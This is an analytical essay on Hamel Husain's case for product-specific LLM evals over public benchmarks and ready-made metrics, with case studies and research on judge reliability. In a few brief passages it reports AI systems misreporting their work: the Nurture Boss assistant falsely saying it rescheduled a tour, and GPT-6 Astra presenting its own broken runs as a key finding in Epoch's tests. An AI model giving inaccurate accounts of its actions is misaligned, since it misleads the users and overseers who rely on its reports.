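# Hamel Husain's case against generic benchmarks and ready-made eval metrics

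## Who Hamel Husain is and how the view developed

Hamel Husain is a machine learning engineer and consultant who writes and teaches about "evals". These are tests of whether software built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does what it should. Husain argues that teams should write evals for their own product, starting from failures they have seen in it, and that public benchmark scores and ready-made quality scores can't replace them.

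Husain has worked in machine learning for more than twenty years, including at Airbnb and GitHub. At GitHub, Husain led the team that created CodeSearchNet, a research project on searching code by meaning. In *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, Husain (2024) calls it a precursor to GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant. A 2019 post listed on Husain's website presents the "CodeSearchNet Challenge" as a way to evaluate the state of code search. Husain had therefore worked on a shared test for models some years before questioning what a product team can learn from such tests.

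Husain then became an independent consultant. One client was Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software. On the podcast o11ycast (*Ep. #79, AI and Otel*), Husain and Honeycomb's Phillip Carter discuss their work on Query Assistant, which turns a question in ordinary English into a database query. By late 2024, by his own count, Husain had helped more than 30 companies.

Much of the later material is joint work with Shreya Shankar, lead author of *Who Validates the Validators?*, a paper on aligning automated grading of LLM outputs with human preferences. The two teach a paid course, AI Evals for Engineers and PMs (product managers). More than 700 people had taken it by July 2025 and more than 5,000 by late 2026, from over 500 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their FAQ, a long list of answers to students' questions, is the main record of their current views.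 It also advertises the course and includes a discount code for readers.

### The terms

The word "evals" covers two different things. One is the *model benchmark*, a shared set of tasks for comparing general-purpose models, often with a public leaderboard. *AI Evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2026), the current version of the FAQ, includes as examples GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Terminal-Bench, a set of complex tasks on a computer's command line.

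A *product eval* tests one *LLM product*, meaning the whole application: the model, its prompts, the retrieval step that looks up documents or records, the tools the model can call, and the ordinary code around them. A product eval for an assistant that cancels orders might check that the assistant picked the right order and waited for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer.

A *generic metric* is a ready-made score meant to apply to any product. Evaluation libraries and platforms offer them under names such as helpfulness, coherence, toxicity or hallucination (making things up). Some measure how closely an output resembles a reference text. Others come from an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to grade the output of another model or product.

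Husain recommends LLM judges for failures that need judgment and that simple code cannot detect, provided the team first compares the judge's verdicts with a person's. Husain and Shankar use two figures for this comparison. The *true positive rate* is the share of real failures that the judge catches, so a judge that catches eight of the 10 failures people find scores 80%. The *true negative rate* is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, so a judge that passes 95 of 100 good outputs scores 95%. A high overall agreement rate can hide a useless judge. If only 5% of outputs fail, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time but catches no failures.

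A *trace* is the full record of one interaction: the user's messages, the model's outputs, the tool calls and the retrieved data. *Error analysis* means reading traces systematically. A reviewer, preferably someone who knows the field the product serves, writes free-form notes on what went wrong, groups the notes into *failure modes* (specific, recurring ways the product goes wrong) and counts them. Reviewers continue until they find no new kinds of failure in new traces, and the team uses the counts to help decide which tests to write. The method is older than LLMs. Husain described it on o11ycast as long-standing practice in machine learning, and Jessica Kerr, one of the hosts, likened it to the way social scientists code interview transcripts.

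### Rechat and Lucy

The first essay is about one client, Rechat, which makes software that real estate agents use to manage contracts, listings, contacts and appointments. Its assistant, Lucy, lets them type a request instead of clicking through menus. In a conference talk, *Building a Domain-Specific LLM Evaluation System*, Husain and Rechat's Emil Sedgh (2024) describe a first prototype, built on GPT-3.5, that was slow and often wrong but compelling when it worked.

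Rewriting the prompts brought rapid progress at first, but performance plateaued as Lucy took on more tasks. Fixing one failure mode led to others, which Husain compares to whack-a-mole, and the prompts grew long and unwieldy as the team tried to cover every special case. Nobody knew how often Lucy succeeded, and developers judged each change by their impression after trying the assistant a few times.

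Husain and Rechat started over with assertions, short pieces of code that either pass or fail. They divided Lucy into features and each feature into scenarios. The listing finder, for instance, turns a request for homes in San Jose with more than three bedrooms and a price under $2 million into a query on Rechat's database. For a test request that should match exactly one home, the assertion `len(listing_array) == 1` checks that the list of results has one entry. Other tests cover requests that should return several listings or none.

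Rechat wrote hundreds of these tests and added more as users exposed new failures. The team had a language model invent test inputs, 50 at a time, so that they didn't have to wait for real ones. One batch paired an instruction to create a contact with a question that should find the same contact. If the database did not return exactly one record, either the creation or the search had failed. A few checks applied to all features, including one that searched Lucy's replies for the long internal identifiers that the database attaches to its records and that users should never see. Husain calls this a "generic test", but it is generic only within Lucy, and it exists because the model receives those identifiers from Rechat's database.

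Husain did not expect every test to pass. In the essay, he describes the acceptable pass rate as a product decision that depends on which failures a company will tolerate. Rechat ran the tests on the automated system that already checked its code, and charted the results in Metabase, an ordinary analytics tool. To find problems that assertions could not catch, the team built its own viewer for reading and labelling traces. It also fine-tuned the model (trained it further on selected examples), because prompting alone could not get Lucy to combine text and interface elements reliably.

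Sedgh reports that the success rate then rose rapidly but gives no figure, and the fine-tuning makes it hard to say how much the tests contributed. Rechat had also been judging Lucy by feel, so the comparison is between product-specific tests and hardly any measurement. That makes Lucy's history good evidence for measuring something, but weaker evidence against generic metrics, which were not part of the comparison.

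### The claim from 2024 to 2026

Husain published that essay on 29 March 2024, and it has only one line of advice about generic measures. In a list of takeaways near the end, Husain advises readers not to "rely on generic evaluation frameworks to measure the quality of your AI" and to build a system for their own problem instead. Husain also complains about vendors whose tools promise to spare people from looking at data, but makes no extended case against ready-made scores.

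Husain and Sedgh accepted some use of such scores in their 2024 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair. According to the conference's written summary, checks for conciseness and toxicity can be useful, though a concise reply may still fail to do what the user asked. Husain objected to teams using readily available metrics as a crutch.

Husain's tone hardened on 29 October 2024 in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (2024), a guide to building LLM judges. "I hate off the shelf metrics", Husain writes, adding that they tend to lead people astray. Husain also reports that whenever he had analysed domain experts' verdicts, they tended not to correlate with the usual scores on a scale of 1 to 5. This claim rests on his experience as a consultant, and the guide gives no data for it. Later in the guide, Husain is milder when answering a reader's question about off-the-shelf LLM judges, writing that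 "Nothing is strictly wrong with them." He says a disciplined team can try them on its own data and see whether they reveal anything valuable, although he has found that they cause more confusion than value. The two remarks are consistent if the problem is mainly how people use the scores, but the first alone gives a much harsher impression.

Husain (2025) made the harshest statement of this view on 24 March 2025 in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, calling generic metrics "worse than useless" and saying that they actively impede progress. Until then, Husain had mainly argued that they mislead people or cannot replace specific tests. Now Husain held that a team with a dashboard of such scores could be worse off than a team without one, and treated the dashboard as an example of the "tools trap", the belief that adopting the right tool will solve a product's problems. The guide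 makes no exceptions to this criticism. On o11ycast, Husain similarly said that off-the-shelf metrics "can be very harmful" because they add noise and confusion, but qualified the claim with "for the most part".

The FAQ, which also carries Shankar's name, followed that summer. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, linked to *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* on 3 July, and Husain's blog feed dates the answer on ready-made metrics to 6 July. The same answer appears on its own page, *Should I use “ready-to-use” evaluation metrics?* (2025), dated 15 August. It begins with "No" and continues, "Generic evaluations waste time and create false confidence." A bracketed exception covers people who use the metrics for exploration. According to the answer, experienced practitioners can use generic scores to find interesting traces once they understand why the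 scores fail as evaluations. The answer also quotes Eleanor Berger, a teaching assistant on the course, who warns of "an illusion of confidence that is unjustified".

A companion answer, *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025), dated 24 July, covers metrics that score how alike two texts are. Its verdict is that they are not useful for judging LLM outputs "in most AI applications", with exceptions for search and recommendation and for measuring how varied a product's outputs are. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, as of 31 July, Husain and Shankar (2025) describe all their answers as sharp opinions about what works in most cases and tell readers to use their judgment. The bare "No" is therefore advice to the typical team, and the summer 2025 texts include some of the qualifications that were missing in March.

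In 2026 the complaint became part of a larger one about lost skills. On 2 March, Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, released instructions that teach AI coding assistants to run product evals, partly because existing tools "nudge you toward generic off-the-shelf metrics" before anyone has looked at the data. Later that month Husain (2026) published *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, an annotated version of a talk from PyAI Conf, a conference for Python programmers. It argues that companies can now add AI to a product without data scientists and have lost the habits of experiment and measurement that data scientists brought. An episode description from the podcast Vanishing Gradients also has Husain calling for a "revenge of the data scientists" and describes hallucination scores as a waste of time.

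Generic metrics are the first of the talk's five pitfalls. The other four are judges that nobody has checked, badly designed experiments, poor data and labels, and too much automation. In the slides, Husain contrasts most teams, which track scores for helpfulness, coherence and hallucination, with a data scientist, who would explore the data, ask what is breaking and work out what would be most valuable to measure first. The resulting metrics have names like "Calendar Scheduling Failure". Husain now calls the ready-made scores "useless for diagnosing your application's failures". This is a narrower criticism than "worse than useless", since a score that cannot diagnose failures might still have some other use. Under the same pitfall, Husain says similarity scores such as ROUGE and BLEU "rarely fit LLM outputs", and a closing list of further pitfalls includes "misusing" them.

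Husain and Shankar revise the FAQ in place, and by the end of September 2026 they had changed its answer on ready-made metrics. The answer still opens with "No", but it now says that generic evaluations waste time and create false confidence "when you use them as quality ...", and that they can still help people find traces to inspect. It no longer includes Berger's warning. The change is mostly in emphasis, since the March 2024 essay had already mentioned measuring quality, and the July 2025 FAQ had already recommended sorting traces by generic scores and reading those with the highest and lowest scores. Husain has not withdrawn the stronger language of the March 2025 guide, and the FAQ still directs newcomers to it.

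Husain added model benchmarks to his written argument later, and treated them more gently. In July 2025, the FAQ's introductory answer on evals excluded them from its subject in a parenthetical remark, and the March 2026 post did much the same in a footnote. The current FAQ discusses them in a separate passage, where Husain and Shankar grant that benchmark scores can help a team choose a promising model to start with, but say the team needs product evals to judge quality on its own tasks.

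## Why a benchmark score says little about a particular product

Husain and Shankar illustrate the limits of model benchmarks with the order-cancelling assistant, an agent (a model that can call tools and act on the results). They write in *AI Evals* that a high score on GPQA Diamond or Terminal-Bench gives a team "little information" on whether the agent will cancel the right order and report the cancellation only once the tool has succeeded.

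They say this is because the benchmarks "don't have access to your systems". The company's order records, its cancellation tool and the messages that tool returns are all private. Suppose the tool returns "request received" when it has only queued the cancellation. An agent that treats this message as confirmation will mislead customers, and no public test could reveal the mistake, because the message exists only in that company's software.

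Husain and Shankar's definitions imply two more reasons, though they don't spell them out in the example. First, the tasks differ. Terminal-Bench is closer to the job than GPQA Diamond because a command-line agent also has to run commands and read their output, but a model could do well on both benchmarks and still cancel the wrong one of two similar orders. Second, a benchmark compares models, while customers use a whole product. If the application code displays a confirmation as soon as the agent calls the tool, customers will get false confirmations whichever model the company uses.

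Husain gives a real example in the podcast interview *How to Master AI Evals*. His client Nurture Boss sells an assistant that answers messages from current and prospective apartment tenants. One person accepted the assistant's offer of a virtual tour, and the assistant confirmed it. But the scheduling tool could only book in-person visits, so it booked one. When the person pointed out that the date was wrong, the assistant called the same tool again, which created a second booking, and said it had rescheduled the tour. A better model might have avoided this if the prompt had explained what the tool could do, but Nurture Boss could not have learned from a benchmark score that its tool couldn't reschedule.

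Benchmark makers can choose tasks that are closer to a product's work. In July 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its version of EnterpriseOps-Gym, which has agents carry out multi-step work in business software across eight areas, including customer service. Claude Fable 5 led with 51%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 50% and GPT-5.5 with 47%. A company choosing a model to cancel orders would learn more from these scores than from scores on science questions, but it wouldn't learn how well the model uses the company's own tools. The grading would also miss some mistakes, because Artificial Analysis grades only the final state of the databases, not the steps taken. If an agent tells a customer too early that an order is cancelled, and the cancellation then goes through, the database ends up the same as if the agent had waited.

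### Coding agents and the dispute over Claude Code

Husain and Shankar make their largest concession to public benchmarks for coding agents. They advise makers of coding agents that handle a wide variety of tasks to start with benchmarks such as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, much as they would for a general-purpose model. For an agent with a narrow workflow, they prefer product evals. The exception makes sense because a general coding agent does roughly what the coding benchmarks test, and in both cases running the code can often show whether the work succeeded.

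Even here they suggest adding a private benchmark of difficult tasks from the company's own work, as OpenAI did when it launched its coding agent, Codex. They also cite GitHub Copilot, whose team tested code completions by removing the bodies of functions from existing projects, having the model rewrite them and running the projects' own tests. The team then ran experiments with users, tracking whether they accepted suggestions and kept the code. The first test is much like a benchmark, so the difference between the two kinds of eval depends on what a team uses a test for as well as how it builds one.

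In 2025 people claimed that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was built without evals, and some took this to mean that other teams could skip them too. The show notes to Lenny's Newsletter's *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, another interview with Husain and Shankar, call that view misleading. In *How to Master AI Evals*, Husain said that some teams can be less rigorous because somebody "upstream" has already done evals for them. Companies that train models test them on a great deal of code, so the makers of a coding application may be able to rely on "dog-fooding", or constant use of their own product, but makers of most other applications cannot.

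Shankar agreed, adding that a team has to do evals, whether it improves its product through dog-fooding or a systematic process. This makes the claim that everyone needs evals hard to refute, since almost any team that pays attention to its product would count as doing them. Claude Code is also an unusual case because the same company makes the model and the product. According to *AI Evals*, the Claude Code team eventually added evals, first for file edits and later for over-engineering, meaning code more complicated than the task requires.

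Husain's answer also weakens the general argument somewhat. He accepts that a team can learn a good deal about a product by testing the model, provided the product adds little to the model and the model's makers have tested that kind of work heavily. Benchmarks can therefore reveal more about some products than others. If model makers come to test customer service as thoroughly as code, more products could fall under the exception, although the tests still wouldn't cover the company's private systems.

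### Whether to switch models

Husain and Shankar write that many developers fixate on choosing a model as the main way to improve their application. The two advise looking at the failures first, and Husain asks, "Does error analysis suggest that your model is the problem?" For example, Nurture Boss's scheduling tool does not offer virtual tours, and a better model will not change that.

Some developers objected in an online discussion of the FAQ. One argued that a clear jump in scores between generations, such as from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4, will easily improve a product, so teams should use the best model they can afford. Another said many systems they had seen performed badly mainly because they ran on an old model. Others replied that a team without its own evals can't tell whether switching models has helped, and one said they had several times found that a supposedly better model did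 no better than its predecessor.

These are all anecdotes, but one also points to a problem with product evals. A developer at the company Cleric reported that new models rarely beat the current one on its evals, because the team has tuned its prompts to the current model. When a new model does only slightly worse, Cleric takes that as a strong sign that it is better for the job. A team that compares models only by their product eval scores may therefore reject an improvement.

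The objection is consistent with Husain's advice not to begin by switching models "without evidence", but it suggests that the advice could discourage teams from trying an easy experiment. Once a team has product evals, it can run them on a new model and adjust the prompts before deciding whether to switch. How often this helps depends on how well general progress in models carries over to the product's particular tasks.

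### What benchmark scores predict

Researchers discuss this problem as one of *construct validity*, a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers from leading conferences that presented language model benchmarks. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

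One of their examples shows how an error-free test can mislead. AIME is a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models have had trouble with. A company that wanted to use the model for invoices could be badly surprised by its mistakes.

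The review supports Husain's caution about reading too much into a score, but it has limits. It covers papers up to 2024, so it misses the more realistic benchmarks of the past two years. Agreement between reviewers who read the same papers was only moderate. Bean and colleagues also looked at how researchers design and justify benchmarks, but a poorly justified benchmark may still predict something useful.

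There is good evidence that benchmark scores predict scores on other benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Researchers who look for common factors behind such scores find a dominant one that appears to reflect mostly model size. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns built a statistical model that treats size and ability separately, and it predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis more accurately than an existing method based on size and performance trends.

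This is a real argument against dismissing benchmarks, since several scores together can give some information about performance on a task that none of them includes. But the tasks Kearns left out were still benchmark tasks, and they didn't involve any company's prompts or tools. A factor that separates small models from large ones also may not separate two of the best. Product teams often have to choose between two of the best models, and a strong overall correlation may be little help with that choice.

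Scores on paid work have risen too. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best score was 2.5% at launch in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In November, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported a score of 41.3% for it, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

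Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also had equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put both at 169 in October. For this pair, the index was a good guide to freelance work. The general rise in scores is weaker evidence, because any two measures that climb over a year will correlate. The Remote Labor Index is itself a model benchmark by Husain and Shankar's definition. Its rise shows that general progress reaches realistic work, which supports the developers who favour upgrading, but an architect's software supplier cannot learn how good a model is at floor plans from a single average across many trades.

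Epoch has compared models' scores on its index with their performance on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had about the same information as a new employee and one attempt per task, without human help. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score the work by the share of the requirements for human employees that it meets. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%, and their index scores were also close, at 166 and 169.

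Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise such work from a person. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues attribute the gap between benchmarks and real work partly to benchmark makers' preference for tasks that are easy to grade, and partly to developers training models for the tests. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try in their tests, and it now partly automates that step.

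Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, got a different result with the next pair of models, which were roughly tied at the top of the index. On Epoch's work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the six models tested met the standard for employees. If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, the newer Astra improved on the index but not on this work, while Fable improved on both.

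This is the clearest recent support for Husain's claim, because a team choosing between the two by index score would have seen almost no difference. But the sample is small. With 11 equally weighted tasks, going from zero to full marks on two would raise the average by 18 points. Another limit is that Epoch tested general-purpose agents on its office work. That is closer to a product eval than GPQA Diamond is, but it leaves out the prompts and code a finished product would add.

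An overall score can mislead partly because it combines many abilities into one number. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee used slightly earlier index estimates, which put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but had Fable ahead on software engineering, by 167 to 164. A team building a coding product could have avoided choosing the wrong model by reading the relevant benchmarks, without writing any tests of its own.

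Even when a benchmark uses realistic tasks, its ranking can depend on whose work the testers choose. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, and ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2. In the same month, Epoch found Astra far behind on Epoch's own work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues wanted to test the fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, so they left out some industries, including real estate, the business that both Lucy and Nurture Boss's assistant serve.

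## How ready-made quality scores work and where they mislead

A team runs generic metrics on its own product's outputs, which avoids one weakness of model benchmarks. But these metrics measure qualities that many products share, and a product can do well on those and still fail at its job. How a score misleads depends on how it works.

### Word overlap and embedding similarity

ROUGE is a family of scores that researchers use to test automatic summaries. It compares an output with a reference text, usually one that a person has written. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the words that the two texts share and combines two fractions:

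- precision = shared words / words in the output
- recall = shared words / words in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a constructed example, the reference is "The house on Oak Street is open for a showing at 3 pm on Friday". If a real estate assistant writes the same sentence with "5 pm", 14 of the 15 words match, so precision and recall are both 14/15 and F1 is 0.93. If it writes "You can visit Oak Street this Friday at 3 pm", the answer is correct but shares only six words with the reference. Precision is 6/10, recall is 6/15 and F1 is 0.48, about half the score of the reply that would send a buyer to the house two hours late.

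BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. A language model turns each word into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its context. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. Its measure is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. Other tools compute one embedding for each whole text and compare those. Both methods should give "visit" some credit for resembling "showing". But "3 pm" and "5 pm" appear in similar contexts, so the wrong time may lower the reply's score very little.

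Husain and Shankar give a similar example in *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?*, in which a real estate assistant suggests showings that aren't available. A few lines of code can check the suggested time against the calendar. A reference text can't replace the calendar, because a slot that was free when someone wrote the reference may be taken a day later.

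The engineer Eugene Yan, in *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work*, reports other problems with using these scores to judge summaries. Good reference summaries take work to produce, and some references are worse than the summaries they are supposed to test. The scores of good and bad summaries also overlap too much for a team to choose a cut-off. Yan's experience supports Husain's, though the two are not entirely independent, since Yan thanks Husain and Shankar for their feedback and advertises their course. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) also found word-overlap scores such as BLEU limited for judging generated policy recommendations, while LLM-based scores were closer to people's judgments.

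Translation is a partial exception. Yan recommends chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, and several models trained on human ratings of translations. These did better than BLEU at an annual translation workshop in 2022 and 2023. Comparison with a reference is more informative for a translation than for an open-ended reply because the source text largely determines what the translation should say.

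### Toxicity classifiers and helpfulness judges

A toxicity classifier, a model trained on texts that people have labelled, scores each output from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic. The team picks a threshold, such as 0.5, and reports the share of outputs above it. Yan describes how HELM, a broad benchmark of language models, did this with a classifier called the Perspective API. Most models produced very little toxic text in ordinary tasks such as summarisation, but several produced it at least 10% of the time when given prompts designed to provoke it. Both versions of the Oak Street sentence would score close to zero, so an assistant could give every buyer the wrong time and still have an excellent toxicity score.

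A helpfulness score usually comes from an LLM judge. The software inserts the user's request and the product's reply into a fixed prompt that specifies what to assess and which scale to use. The judge returns a number, and the software averages the numbers over many replies. In Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications, users can choose a judge model and then select "Helpfulness" from a menu of metrics.

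Suppose a buyer asks when the Oak Street house is open, and the assistant wrongly answers "5 pm on Friday". The reply is clear, polite and direct, so a judge that receives only the question and the reply could reasonably give it 5 out of 5. If the judge also received the calendar, it might catch the error. Husain and Shankar advise teams to give each judge the parts of the trace that it needs for its particular failure mode, but the designer of a generic metric can't know which parts those are.

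### Whether the scores track expert judgment

Husain and Shankar first object that generic metrics measure "abstract qualities that may not matter for your use case". For example, the logical coherence prompt in AWS's *Amazon Nova Micro* has the judge check whether a reply's arguments follow from one another, but a reply that gives the time of a showing contains no argument. Coherence would matter much more for an assistant that writes legal memos, so whether a quality is too abstract depends on the product.

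Husain bases his claim that experts' verdicts tend not to correlate with 1-to-5 scores on his consulting work, but researchers have tested related claims. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports correlations of 0.29 to 0.49 between LLM judges' ratings and people's ratings of helpfulness. On this scale, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, a correlation of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the human ratings. For readability, *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) found rank correlations of up to 0.73, and LLM judges did better than older formulas.

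Human and model scores agree most when the quality being scored is well defined. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items from six benchmarks. They compared the average human and model scores for each item, using a measure of agreement that equals 1 when the two always match. When items were scored from 0 to 5, agreement was 0.86 for toxicity and 0.52 for answers to open-ended questions.

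These results contradict the claim if it means that ready-made scores never track human judgment. But Husain was comparing scores with experts' verdicts on whether a product had done what the user wanted, while most of these studies compare people's and models' ratings of the same quality. A model's ratings of coherence could match people's perfectly and still not show whether the product had given users the wrong showing times.

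*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Husain's comparison. The researchers had five models write one-sentence interpretations of excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. They scored the sentences with five of Bedrock's ready-made metrics, and trained evaluators rated 60 of the sentences for accuracy, nuance and coherence. The automatic scores captured the broad differences between models but differed substantially in size from the human ratings. Bedrock's coherence score came closest to the human ratings, although the comparison covered only five models. Its faithfulness and correctness scores were often wrong for individual excerpts, especially when the speaker's meaning was not literal. The two safety metrics were almost unrelated to the quality of the interpretations. Han and colleagues conclude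 that such scores are better for eliminating weak models than for replacing human judgment.

### What to do with a 3 or a 4

Husain also objects that nobody knows what to do with a 3 or a 4. Averages make this worse. If one product gets a 5 on 90 of 100 replies and a 1 on the other 10, its average is 4.6. Another product that gets a 5 on 60 replies and a 4 on 40 has the same average. The first product is failing one user in ten, while the second may have no serious problem, and a dashboard that shows only the average would not distinguish them.

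Husain adds that different people interpret the scale differently. Li and colleagues' figures support this for open-ended answers. The average of 12 people's scores had a reliability of 0.90, which corresponds to about 0.43 for one person by the standard formula for averaged ratings. A single reviewer's 3 or 4 is therefore a poor guide to what another reviewer would give.

This does not show that pass/fail labels are better, because Li and colleagues did not test them. They found that a 0-to-5 scale gave closer agreement between people and models than 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, but they also cite earlier studies in which people rated language more consistently on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones. Husain and Shankar's claim that 1-to-5 ratings need larger samples to detect a difference is also doubtful. Reducing a scale to two categories usually throws away information, so a comparison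 needs more examples. They could still be right when the differences between neighbouring grades are mostly noise.

Pass/fail verdicts also require judgment. In one sample review in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, an assistant cancels a flight without asking the customer to confirm. Husain passes it because it did what the customer asked, though he calls the missing step a "critical oversight". Another expert might fail it. Husain therefore asks reviewers to write a critique with each verdict. From this one, a developer would know to add a confirmation step, but the developer would learn just as much from the same critique with a score of 4. The better argument for pass/fail is that it makes the expert decide which problems are serious enough to count as failures.

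### Unseen prompts and changing criteria

In the "illusion of confidence" remark quoted in *Should I use “ready-to-use” evaluation metrics?*, Berger says of people who use ready-made evals, "you don't know what they actually do". This is not true of every vendor. AWS's *Built-in metric evaluator prompts for model-as-a-judge evaluation jobs* links to the full prompts behind Bedrock's metrics, so users can see what the judge is told to look for. The criticism is fair for tools that hide their prompts and for teams that never read the published ones.

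Small changes to a judge's prompt can affect its scores. To simulate an unannounced change in scoring policy, *Who Drifted* (2026) kept the same judge model and 0-to-4 scale but added an instruction to choose the lower score when undecided between two. If a vendor did this without telling its customers, their products' scores could fall even though the products hadn't changed.

The false confidence is harder to measure. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) argues that people without long experience of evaluation may take a high score to mean that a system no longer makes mission-critical errors. This is a plausible account of what Berger describes, but it rests on argument rather than experiment.

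Another problem is that people change their criteria as they read outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to grade outputs and looks for automatic checks that match the grades. The sample task was to pick out well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets.

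Some participants wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output. Others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two at first failed any output with an entity that was not a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. Another two had the same rule against hashtags but interpreted it differently. One did not want Nike extracted at all if the tweet said "#Nike", while the other wanted Nike extracted without the hash sign. EvalGen gave them both the same code, which suited only the second.

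No ready-made metric could have settled that disagreement. But eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well EvalGen's suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. A language model had written the suggestions from the task's prompt, which made them more specific than "helpfulness". Still, the participants hadn't needed to discover every criterion by reading outputs. The study was small, and most participants had not chosen the task.

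Later work extends the idea of criteria drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticises several evaluation tools for making users state their criteria at the start, and presents one that builds scoring rules from examples instead. That tool still produces scores, which suggests that criteria drift is an argument against fixing criteria too early rather than against using scales. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate research ideas in two rounds, with some ideas repeated to separate changes in the raters' standards from changes in the ideas. Product evals need a similar precaution, because a check that matched an expert's wishes in January may no longer match them in June.

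### Pass/fail checks and validated judges

Husain and Shankar recommend replacing generic scores with one pass/fail check for each important failure mode. Code can check showing times, while a failure such as confusing one type of client with another needs an LLM judge. To measure partial success, they suggest using several small checks. A team can then report that a reply included four of five expected facts instead of rating its accuracy from 1 to 5.

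To test a judge against human labels, Husain and Shankar suggest labelling 100 to 200 examples per failure mode and splitting them into three groups. A small group can supply examples for the judge's prompt. The team uses the second group to find where the judge disagrees with the human labels and improve the prompt, and keeps the third for a final test. Without the third group, the team may tune the judge to the examples it has already seen.

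Husain's best-documented case is Honeycomb's Query Assistant. According to *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Husain sent Phillip Carter a spreadsheet of users' questions, the queries generated from them, and an LLM judge's critiques and verdicts. Carter added his own critiques and verdicts. For instance, he marked one query as bad because it charted the longest duration over time instead of finding the slowest trace. Husain used Carter's feedback to revise the judge's prompt, and after three rounds the judge and Carter agreed more than 90% of the time.

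About half of the examples were failures, so a judge could not have reached 90% by passing everything. But Carter said reading the judge's critiques had shown him he was being inconsistent about some unusual cases, so some of the agreement may have come from Carter changing his ratings to match the judge's. Honeycomb's judge gave one overall verdict on each query, so its results are better evidence for checking judges against an expert than for having a separate judge for each failure mode.

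Raw agreement becomes misleading when failures are rare. Suppose a product produces 1,000 outputs, of which 5% fail, and its judge has a true positive rate of 80% and a true negative rate of 95%. On average, the results would be:

| | Failing outputs | Good outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 40 | 47.5 | 87.5 |
| Judge passes | 10 | 902.5 | 912.5 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with people on 94.25% of the outputs, slightly less than the 95% for a judge that passes everything. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is about 0.55 for the first judge and 0 for the second.

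The judge also flags 8.75% of the outputs, although only 5% fail, and more than half of its flags are false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that statisticians developed for imperfect medical tests. Applied to failures, it is:

failure rate = (share flagged + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

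Here that gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5%.

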